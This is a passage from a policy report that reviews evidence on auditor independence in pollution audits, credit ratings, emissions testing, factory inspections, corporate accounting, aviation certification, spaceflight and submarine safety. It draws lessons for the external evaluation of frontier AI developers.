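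In the final study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the team found that the extra inspections increased compliance only slightly, and suspected that they were poorly targeted. When the Board chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the Board assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The random inspections often went to factories that weren't polluting enough to face a serious penalty.

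The preliminary estimate for inspections is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of the audit reform, so the results don't prove that improving audits works better than adding inspections. They do suggest that extra checking achieves little unless it finds serious violations and somebody acts on them. Random selection suits back-checks better than inspections, because back-checks are meant to keep every auditor honest and don't have to find the worst factory.

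### Which conditions hold for AI developers

The researchers' accounts differ on how far the result extends. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network that several of them belong to, calls it reasonable to assume that adapted reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets. In the published article, the researchers warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors. In the funder's report, they expect the reform to matter less even for Gujarat's larger factories, whose auditors are mostly nonprofit institutions with reputations to protect, though the team had no data on them. Nonprofits often evaluate frontier AI developers, so these developers may resemble the larger factories more than the ones in the trial.

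Some of the conditions in Gujarat hold for AI developers, at least in part:

- The company under examination chooses its auditor, as OpenAI did in 2026.
- There are a few dozen auditors, about as many as the 34 to 42 firms in the trial. But the Gujarat firms were all certified for the same job, while a group that tests for biological risks can't easily replace one that tests for deception.
- A second team can repeat the measurement. This is true of a fixed test on a fixed version of a model, with scoring rules agreed in advance. It isn't true of a judgement about whether managers took a warning seriously.

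Other conditions are missing:

- Gujarat had numerical legal limits, so an auditor's error had a size and a direction. AI has no agreed equivalent.
- The back-checkers arrived unannounced and took their own samples, whereas a second AI evaluator would need the developer's permission.
- There were hundreds of factories, so the researchers could average an auditor's errors over many readings, and an auditor could upset one factory without losing most of its business. With only a few developers, both would be harder.
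- An outside body assigned the auditors and paid them.
- The reports went to a regulator that had cut off the power or water of about 10% of the factories in the year before the trial. Even so, about 30% of factories filed no audit in a typical year, often without punishment. The assessments that AI developers commissioned in 2026 were voluntary, and an adverse report carried no set penalty.

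## Records of ratings, emissions tests, factory inspections and company accounts

The Gujarat trial changed the selection, pay and supervision of auditors together, so it couldn't show what each change achieved. Years of routine records from other trades can sometimes separate such effects, because they cover cases where one arrangement changed while the rest stayed the same. For example, a credit-rating agency started charging companies instead of investors, or a new emissions-testing garage opened near an old one. Nobody assigned these changes at random, so each comparison needs some reason to believe that nothing else explains the difference.

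### When the party being judged starts to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, from AAA down to D. They used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. For about four years in between, both agencies rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers.

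Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers. While S&P still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't easily explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

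The study covered bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. In a summary of it, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The rise saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

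But a higher rating may still be accurate. Bonsall's *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies charging investors. It interprets the rise in ratings that Jiang and colleagues found as a sign that agencies were better informed. A plausible reason is that agencies take account of a company's private information only if the company pays them, as Becker and Milbourn explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011). An agency that has seen a sound company's plans may be right to rate it higher.

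Both findings could be true, since an agency can rank borrowers more accurately while grading them all a little generously. The increases were concentrated among bonds with high fees, which looks like favouritism, although an agency might also study its best-paying clients more carefully. If an AI evaluator reached a milder conclusion after months inside a developer, it would be similarly unclear whether favouritism or closer study explained the change.

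More recent comparisons don't show that ratings are better when investors pay for them. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Because the study included only one investor-paid agency, it can't separate the effect of the payment model from that agency's other strengths and weaknesses. Investors aren't neutral either, because those who already own a bond may want its rating to stay high, as Becker and Milbourn point out.

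Investors who can see both issuer-paid and investor-paid ratings seem to make some allowance for the difference. Badoer, Demiroglu and James, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, find that investors demand higher interest when the issuer-paid rating is the higher of the two. (James discloses that S&P once retained him as a paid expert in litigation, which if anything makes this finding more credible.) Readers of an AI audit rarely have a second opinion to compare it with.

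Factory inspections provide a cleaner test of how payment affects auditors. Many Western brands send inspectors, known as social auditors, to check their suppliers for child labour, unpaid wages and unsafe buildings. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, a few weeks after social auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows had trapped some of the workers.

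*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by the same auditing company between 2004 and 2009. It compared inspections of the same factory at different times. Inspectors recorded an average of about 6.5 violations when the brand paid for the inspection and about 5.9, or 8% fewer, when the factory or an intermediary paid. The brands nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that they based this on how well a factory was run.

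The effect looks small compared with the falsification in Gujarat, although a count of violations isn't directly comparable with a share of false passes. One likely reason is that the brands usually kept control of the inspections even when the factories paid. A factory that can't replace its inspector has less influence over the result, as the economic models predict.

### What competition does to strictness

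People often propose more competition as a remedy for a lax rating industry. Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to study the effects of competition. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten of the bond ratings in a typical industry in 1997, and about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so they could compare how S&P and Moody's behaved where the new competition was strong and where it was weak.

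S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings where Fitch had a larger market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the figure was one in nine and only marginally significant. The ratings also became less closely related to how investors priced each bond.

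The ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one analysis, in industries where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This matters because higher ratings alone might have been harmless if everyone had understood the new scale.

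Becker and Milbourn also tested several innocent explanations. Fitch didn't grow faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning higher profits. Default hadn't become harder to predict, since companies' accounts predicted it just as well in industries where Fitch had a larger market share. Rating shopping, in which a company publishes only the rating it likes, is also an unlikely cause, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn conclude that the two older agencies probably had less future profit to protect, and so less reason to guard their reputations.

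Other researchers dispute this. Bae, Kang and Wang's *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share and found no relation between it and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. The effect also varies with the competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined government ratings from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

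The evidence from vehicle emissions tests is stronger. New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test at a licensed garage and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most garages also sell repairs, so a regular customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

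Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, Bennett and colleagues calculate that one more competitor led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect of each competitor was small, but garages in busy areas had many competitors.

The most likely explanation is fraud, which the testing rules made easier with older cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but the computer then shows that some of its own checks haven't run yet. The rules allowed two unfinished checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If competition had merely made garages better at repairs, the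 pass rate of newer cars should have risen too.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 garages run by city governments, universities and utilities for their own vehicles. The pass rate at these garages didn't rise with the number of other garages nearby. Where there were none nearby, it was about 4 percentage points lower than at garages open to the public, after allowing for the vehicles' age, model and mileage. These garages had no formal independence, because they were testing their own organisations' vehicles. They may have been stricter because they couldn't lose a customer by failing a vehicle, although fleet vehicles may also get heavier use than private cars.

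New York's fixed prices for emissions tests didn't prevent leniency, since drivers could still choose the garage. Garages that can't compete on price have to compete on something else, and many drivers want a pass. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. A standard fee for AI audits could have the same weakness if developers still chose their auditors.

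Garages can also respond quickly to a stricter standard without making cars any cleaner. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The number of readings also dropped suddenly at the legal limit, a pattern similar to the suspicious cluster in Gujarat.

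Competition sometimes improves checkers' work instead of making them more lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite research in which competition between stock analysts improved their forecasts. Investors pay indirectly for these forecasts and soon learn whether they were right, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years. Becker and Milbourn also cite a study in which credit ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market. More competition among AI auditors would therefore help most if the people relying on the audits chose the auditors and could soon discover their mistakes, neither of which is true at present.

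### Who is on the team

Factory inspection results also depend on who does the inspecting. Short and colleagues found that a team recorded about 4% fewer violations if one of its members had inspected the factory before. They allowed for the number of earlier inspections, so this isn't simply because factories fix problems over time. Returning inspectors may have become friendly with the managers, or looked in the same places as last time and missed new problems.

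A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a graduate degree on the team made no detectable difference. Teams with longer-serving members also recorded more violations, but each extra year added less than the one before.

All-female teams recorded about 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7% more. Short and colleagues suggest that women may follow rules more strictly, which would affect what they report, and that female factory workers may talk more openly to them, which would affect what they detect. The records don't distinguish between these explanations. Neither involves money, so a team with no financial ties could still miss violations because of who its members are.

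All these results are counts of recorded violations, and a higher count doesn't always mean a better inspection. Short and colleagues cite research suggesting that new government inspectors tend to report every trivial breach because they can't yet tell which ones matter. An inexperienced AI auditor might similarly list many minor faults and miss a serious one.

Surprise inspections recorded only slightly more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This is consistent with the success of back-checks in Gujarat, because an inspector can still be lenient with a factory that had no chance to prepare.

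### Arthur Andersen's two jobs at Enron

The best-known failure of an auditor with conflicting interests is Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, an energy trading company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, which checks a company's controls on behalf of its management. As outside auditor, Andersen was therefore judging a system that its own staff helped to run.

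Andersen also advised on some of the transactions it later audited. Enron used partnerships, several of them run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. An investigation by Enron's board found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals. An Andersen auditor who then objected to the accounting would have been criticising the firm's own advice. An AI auditor would face the same problem when judging a safeguard it had designed.

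Some people at Andersen objected, including Carl Bass, a member of the firm's technical standards group, who opposed several of Enron's accounting treatments. Enron complained about him, and in 2001 Andersen took him off its work for the company. That February, senior partners had discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, and they kept it. According to a record of the meeting, Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year.

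Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars, and went bankrupt a few weeks later. By then, staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed large numbers of documents about the company. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

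Andersen's collapse counts against DeAngelo's argument that large auditors are more independent because they have more to lose. The firm earned around $9 billion a year worldwide, and well under 1% of that came from Enron, yet it put all its other business at risk. But the Houston office and the partner in charge of the audit made many of the decisions, and Enron was extremely important to them.

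The Enron case alone can't show which of Andersen's ties to the company compromised its audits. Many of Enron's accountants, including the chief accounting officer, had previously worked for Andersen, so friendship and shared training may have mattered as much as consulting fees. Even without the consulting, Andersen would have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

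Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which dealt with several ties between listed companies and their auditors:

- Auditors may no longer sell certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, internal audit and the design of financial computer systems. They may still give tax advice if the company's audit committee approves it in advance.
- The audit committee, made up of directors who don't work for the company, must appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. Managers used to do this in many companies.
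- The partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over to someone else after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or senior finance officers worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year.
- A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms. It inspects those with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years.

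The company still pays its auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Congress considered forcing companies to change firms and asked its own audit office to study the idea. In 2003 the office advised waiting to see how the other reforms worked. Since 2016 the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions allowed.

### Do consulting fees make auditors lenient?

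In 2001, American companies began to publish what they paid their auditors for different services, which let researchers test the suspicion that Enron had raised about these fees. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used a measure called discretionary accruals to look for signs that managers at about 3,000 companies had manipulated profits.

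A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay their bills. Researchers use the company's sales and assets to predict the usual size of the resulting adjustments, called accruals. They treat the unexplained part as discretionary, meaning that managers may have chosen it to change the reported profit. Frankel and colleagues found that companies paying relatively more for consulting had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to only just meet analysts' profit forecasts.

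*Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) examined going-concern opinions, which auditors must give when they doubt that a company can survive the next year. Clients dislike these opinions because they frighten lenders. Among 1,158 companies in financial difficulty, the paper found that auditors who earned more from consulting for a company were no less likely to give it a going-concern opinion.

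These results conflict less than they seem to. Auditors are unlikely to face consequences for quietly accepting an optimistic estimate, but when a company goes bankrupt a few months after receiving a clean opinion, people ask why there was no warning. Auditors may therefore yield to a client on small matters of judgement and resist where a mistake would be conspicuous, as the economic models would predict.

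Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, repeated the work on accruals but adjusted for each company's performance, and most of the association with consulting fees disappeared. A simpler explanation for the association is that companies that are growing fast or reorganising have unusual accounts and also buy a lot of advice, so the two can occur together even if the auditor is honest.

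Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, looked at whether companies later had to correct their published accounts, a more direct sign of a bad audit. Fees for internal audit and computer systems, two of the services that Congress had banned, had no consistent relation to these corrections. Companies that paid their auditor more for tax advice made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned about the business from the tax work. Companies that paid more for a miscellaneous group of other services made more corrections. The results are mixed, although Short and colleagues cite the study as evidence that auditors are lax with paying clients.

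### Should companies have to change auditors?

Supporters of compulsory auditor rotation argue that a new auditor has no friendships or earlier approvals to protect. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the business. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a company, and found no increase when the relationship was long.

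Arthur Andersen's collapse was closer to an experiment, because it forced all its clients to find a new firm at the same time. Some followed their old Andersen team to its new employer, while others hired a team they had not worked with before. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) found no sign that accounts improved more at the companies that changed teams. This is fairly good evidence against large benefits from rotation, but every auditor in America was probably more careful by then, which could have hidden a difference.

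The evidence is more favourable for changing only the partner, which keeps most of the firm's knowledge. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality*, a study of Australian companies, Carey and Simnett (2006) found that partners who had stayed for more than seven years were less likely to give a going-concern opinion to a client in difficulty, but that long tenure had no such effect on accruals.

*Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses records that researchers seldom see, of the corrections that auditors in China made to companies' accounts before publication. China requires audit partners to rotate, and auditors made more corrections in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The increase before the change suggests that partners are more careful when they know a colleague will soon read their work, and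 the increase after it suggests that the new partner takes a fresh look at the accounts.

The second effect doesn't depend on the newcomer knowing more than the old partner, so it might also work in AI. An evaluator embedded in a developer could expect a successor from another team to review its notes, including those on tests it chose not to run. The notes would preserve some of the evaluator's knowledge, and someone else would still look at its judgements. But a successor who also wants to please the client has little reason to expose a predecessor. In Gujarat, auditors had to leave each factory after three years and still falsified readings.

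### Auditors who go to work for their clients

Auditors often move to companies they have audited. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies employing a former partner of their audit firm as an executive or director had larger unexplained accruals than other companies and were more likely to just meet analysts' forecasts. *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms* (Lennox, 2005) found that companies were more likely to get a clean audit opinion if one of their executives had worked for the audit firm.

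Auditors may trust a former manager who now works for the company they audit, and that person knows what they check and what they usually let pass. Auditors who hope for a similar job may also not want to upset a potential employer. A one-year waiting period, such as the American one, does more to reduce the first two problems than the third.

Companies with former auditors in senior jobs may get clean opinions because they keep better accounts. In *The Auditor-to-Client Revolving Door and Earnings Quality*, Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found little evidence that companies manipulated profits more after hiring finance executives directly from their auditors. The effect may depend on seniority, since a former partner has more influence over an audit team than a former junior. It is still unclear whether a connection to a former colleague itself changes the auditor's judgement.

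### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB's inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. They don't usually redo the audit. The PCAOB publishes the deficiencies they find without naming the clients. It keeps criticisms of the firm's general quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

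*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in America. The PCAOB wants to inspect these auditors, but some governments refused to let it in. Auditors in countries that allowed inspections gave more going-concern opinions and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than auditors in countries that didn't. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, so a permanent difference between the countries can't easily explain the result.

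*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) reports that after inspectors found more deficiencies at an audit firm, its auditors became more likely to criticise the internal controls of clients whose accounts were in fact wrong. The criticism was justified in those cases, which suggests that the rise in harsh opinions was not just defensiveness. The firms also charged higher fees, presumably because they did more work.

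Official inspection doesn't always solve the problem. New York State made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of garages in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109, yet many garages apparently kept passing dirty cars. Garages leave little evidence of how they did a test, whereas audit firms have to keep papers that an inspector can read years later. Inspectors of AI auditors would need similar records, such as transcripts, scoring decisions and notes on abandoned tests. Lamoreaux's study suggests that inspectors' right of access matters too. A developer's confidentiality agreement could block that access, much as some governments did.

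### Why the studies disagree

Researchers can rarely see the quality of an audit, so they infer it from signs such as accruals, warnings and later corrections. Unusual accruals may reflect an unusual business rather than a bad audit, and a bad audit can look like a good one if nobody discovers the error and the company never corrects its accounts. Few studies of company accounts have a check comparable to the second measurement of the same chimney in Gujarat.

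Clients also choose their auditors, for reasons that affect the results. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 companies are in trouble, and half of those change auditor in a given year, compared with 5% of the rest. The new auditors take on 50 troubled companies and 45 healthy ones, so more than half of their clients are in trouble, compared with one in 18 among companies that kept their auditor. New auditors would have a higher rate of failures even if they were much better than the old ones. This is a serious problem for the studies that link fraud to an auditor's early years, but less of one for the evidence from Andersen's clients, who all had to leave.

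The longer an auditor works with a company, the better it may become at finding faults and the less willing it may be to report them. These effects can cancel out even if both are large. If a new auditor finds 60% of serious faults and reports 90% of those, it reports 54% of all the faults. After ten years it might find 80% but report only 67% of them, again about 54%. A policy that preserved the auditor's knowledge of the company and restored its willingness to report would raise the share to 72%, but a researcher who measured only the final reports would conclude that tenure makes no difference and see no point in such a policy.

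### Findings that recur across industries

A dash in the table marks a combination that none of these studies tested directly.

| | Credit ratings | Emissions tests | Factory inspections | Company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked party pays | Higher ratings, perhaps better informed | – | Fewer violations recorded | – |
| More competitors | Disputed | More passes | – | – |
| Auditor sells other services | – | – | – | Mixed |
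| Long acquaintance | – | – | Slightly fewer violations recorded | Mixed |
| Former auditors work for the client | – | – | – | Mostly more lenient, cause disputed |
| Official inspection of auditors | – | Leniency persisted | – | Stricter and probably more accurate |

Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* reviews many such studies and lists long relationships, the chance to sell other services and competition among the conditions that make auditors more lenient. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others. Auditors in several industries are more lenient towards customers who can take their business elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from the garages, where researchers could compare customers who were likely to leave with those who weren't. Garages facing more competition passed ordinary cars more often, but not luxury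 cars, whose owners seldom switched garages.

The effects of consulting fees and long relationships vary much more. Both can give auditors knowledge of a client as well as loyalty to it, and which effect is stronger probably depends on how hard the client's work is to understand. A garage learns little about emissions from testing the same car every year, while an auditor may need years to understand a bank. Frontier AI is closer to banking in this respect, so evidence from garages and factories probably understates how much knowledge would be lost if an AI auditor left a developer too soon.

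Many of these effects are also too small to notice in a single audit. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8% difference that payment made in the factories, researchers would need about 270 inspections of each kind, even if the counts varied only by chance. Accumulating that many comparable AI audits could take many years because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few dozen evaluating organisations. A bias of the same size could go undetected in the records during that time.

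## Case histories from aviation, spaceflight, medical devices and nuclear power

Investigators in official inquiries can demand emails and question witnesses, so they can find out what happened inside an organisation when a checker had doubts. Statistical records seldom show this. The inquiries also show that a checker can depend on the builders for some things but not others, which most of the statistics miss.

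### The Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

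The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, because it has too few engineers to check everything and a manufacturer's staff know the product best. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. About 1,500 Boeing employees held this authority, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 24 engineers, roughly one for every 60 employees.

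Boeing paid and supervised these delegates. Manufacturers had paid many of their predecessors too, but under the older system the FAA appointed each delegate, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system that the FAA finished introducing in 2009, Boeing chose the delegates, and its managers acted as intermediaries between them and the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone. This is one person's recollection, but by this account the power to end a delegate's career moved from the FAA to the company, which still paid the salary. The economic models treat this kind of change as important.

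In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the delegates who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found several warnings that never reached the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four delegates knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
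- In 2013 a delegate agreed that Boeing should describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. (Boeing's lawyer replied that the meeting had simply agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that, according to the same record, Boeing would use the name only internally.)
- In 2015 a delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one asked whether pilots could cope if it kept activating. Colleagues explained these concerns away.

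The committee concluded that delegation creates inherent conflicts of interest. Democratic staff wrote the report, but many of its figures come from an international panel of regulators and from the transport department's inspector general, so it doesn't rest on one party's view.

The crashes might have happened even if someone other than Boeing had paid the delegates. No rule required the delegates to pass on most of this information, so some of them might have kept quiet whoever employed them. People with no tie to Boeing also failed. FAA test pilots knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in 2016, but they didn't tell the FAA colleagues who had agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour about the MAX's rudder cables and about lightning protection on the 787.

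### What Congress changed, and what happened next

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tried to weaken employers' control over the delegates who check aircraft for the FAA. Boeing still employs and pays its delegates, but the FAA now has to approve each new one. Delegates may speak to the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can be fined. Manufacturers also have to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.

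The FAA had already accused Boeing of abusing that control over delegates. In 2020 it alleged that managers had harassed delegates to make them inspect faster, threatened to replace them, and refused a promotion interview to a well-qualified manager who had reported undue pressure, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). Anchorage Daily News (2020) reported that the largest part of the proposed fine was for making delegates answer to managers who should have had no say in their inspections.

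The pressure continued after the new law. A panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, and the FAA later proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around that time. It found that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off an aircraft the delegate had already decided didn't comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Accident investigators blamed the blowout on both Boeing's lapses and ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA, the independent checker (Michigan Public, 2025).

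The FAA has since produced a rare comparison between inside and outside checkers. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that, in eight months of data, findings on production quality were comparable whoever issued the certificates. It gave the whole job back to Boeing in July 2026.

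Boeing's delegates did not record fewer faults than the FAA's inspectors, as they should have if they had been lenient. This is evidence that employees can check their own company's work honestly. But Boeing knew that the results would decide whether it recovered its authority, and it may behave differently now that it has. The comparison also covers only the inspection of finished aircraft against an approved design. With MCAS, the design itself was at fault, and judging a design leaves more room for opinion.

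The FAA itself has taken a larger part in design work. In August 2026, after a review that took almost a decade, it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and how pilots react.

### Columbia and the shuttle programme's own safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had also come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers refused.

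NASA employed both the people who built the shuttle and the people who checked its safety. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their budget, and the programme's managers, who were responsible for its cost and schedule, could also waive its technical requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident partly to years of limited resources and schedule pressure. No one at NASA stood to make a profit, so a public body can evidently put its safety staff under the same sort of pressure as a company with a product to sell.

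The board wanted a separate technical authority, and set out its powers in unusual detail. According to Spaceflight Now, this authority would:

- set the technical standards and be the only body able to grant waivers from them
- decide which events count as anomalies
- verify independently that the shuttle was ready to launch
- get its money directly from NASA headquarters, not from the shuttle programme.

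Giving someone outside the shuttle programme the power to decide what counts as an anomaly would have mattered for Columbia, because managers had classed lost foam as routine and so had no reason to stop flying. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Stephen Turcotte, a member of the accident investigation board, told *Flight International*. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is an incident or a quirk.

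NASA put the new authority in its chief engineer's office. SpaceRef reports that a group that reviewed the changes was satisfied because the people who judged waivers would no longer be under the programme's budget and schedule pressure. The new reporting line did not fix the fuel tank, and large pieces of foam still came off during the next launch, in July 2005.

The following year NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded objections to another launch because of the foam, though they accepted that the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, overruled them, and the shuttle flew and returned safely. Only someone more senior than the programme's managers could overrule them, and he had to do so openly and in his own name. If the shuttle had been lost, everyone would have known who took the risk. A recorded objection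 of this kind is weaker than a power to stop a launch, but much stronger than a memo that a manager can ignore.

### SUBSAFE and the separation of powers

The US Navy has used a similar separation for much longer. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme to ensure that a submarine's hull stays watertight and that the crew can recover from flooding. It divides authority among three groups:

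- Programme managers are responsible for getting a submarine built or repaired, on time and within budget.
- The technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow any departure from them. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that he held this position for SUBSAFE.
- The safety and quality assurance staff check that the work meets the requirements and that the records prove it.

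Suppose a weld on a seawater pipe turns out to be slightly too thin a week before a submarine is due to sail. The programme manager can accept a delay and have it redone, or ask the technical authority to approve it as it is, but can't approve it alone, however urgent the mission. If the technical authority approves it, the safety staff still check that the paperwork matches the weld. All three groups belong to the same naval command and may see one another every day, but the people who would suffer from a delay can't decide that a risk is acceptable.

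The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and has since lost one, the Scorpion, which SUBSAFE had not certified. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports Sullivan's testimony that the programme's staff hear about the Thresher at annual training, to prevent complacency. The fall in losses is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the division of authority contributed. SUBSAFE also brought in stricter designs, better testing and detailed records of materials, and early submarines were primitive, so losses would probably have fallen anyway.

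The system also missed a fraud that lasted from 1985 to 2017. The head of metallurgy at a Tacoma foundry that made steel castings for submarine hulls falsified strength tests for about half the steel it produced for the Navy. She worked for the supplier, but prosecutors didn't accuse her of doing it for money, and she told investigators she thought one of the Navy's test conditions was stupid. A colleague preparing to take over her job noticed the suspicious results, much as Chinese audit partners seem to take a fresh look at accounts they inherit.

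Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, has no separate safety office, but it still divides authority, so it is weaker evidence against separate checkers than it may seem. According to NASA (2003), a follow-up to an earlier NASA report (2002) on SUBSAFE, Naval Reactors doesn't need a safety office because it has built safety so thoroughly into its ordinary work. Critical decisions there need the agreement of all the relevant technical managers as well as the programme manager, so no one person can sacrifice safety to meet a schedule. The director also serves for eight years, far longer than most officers hold a post, and so has less reason to please anybody.

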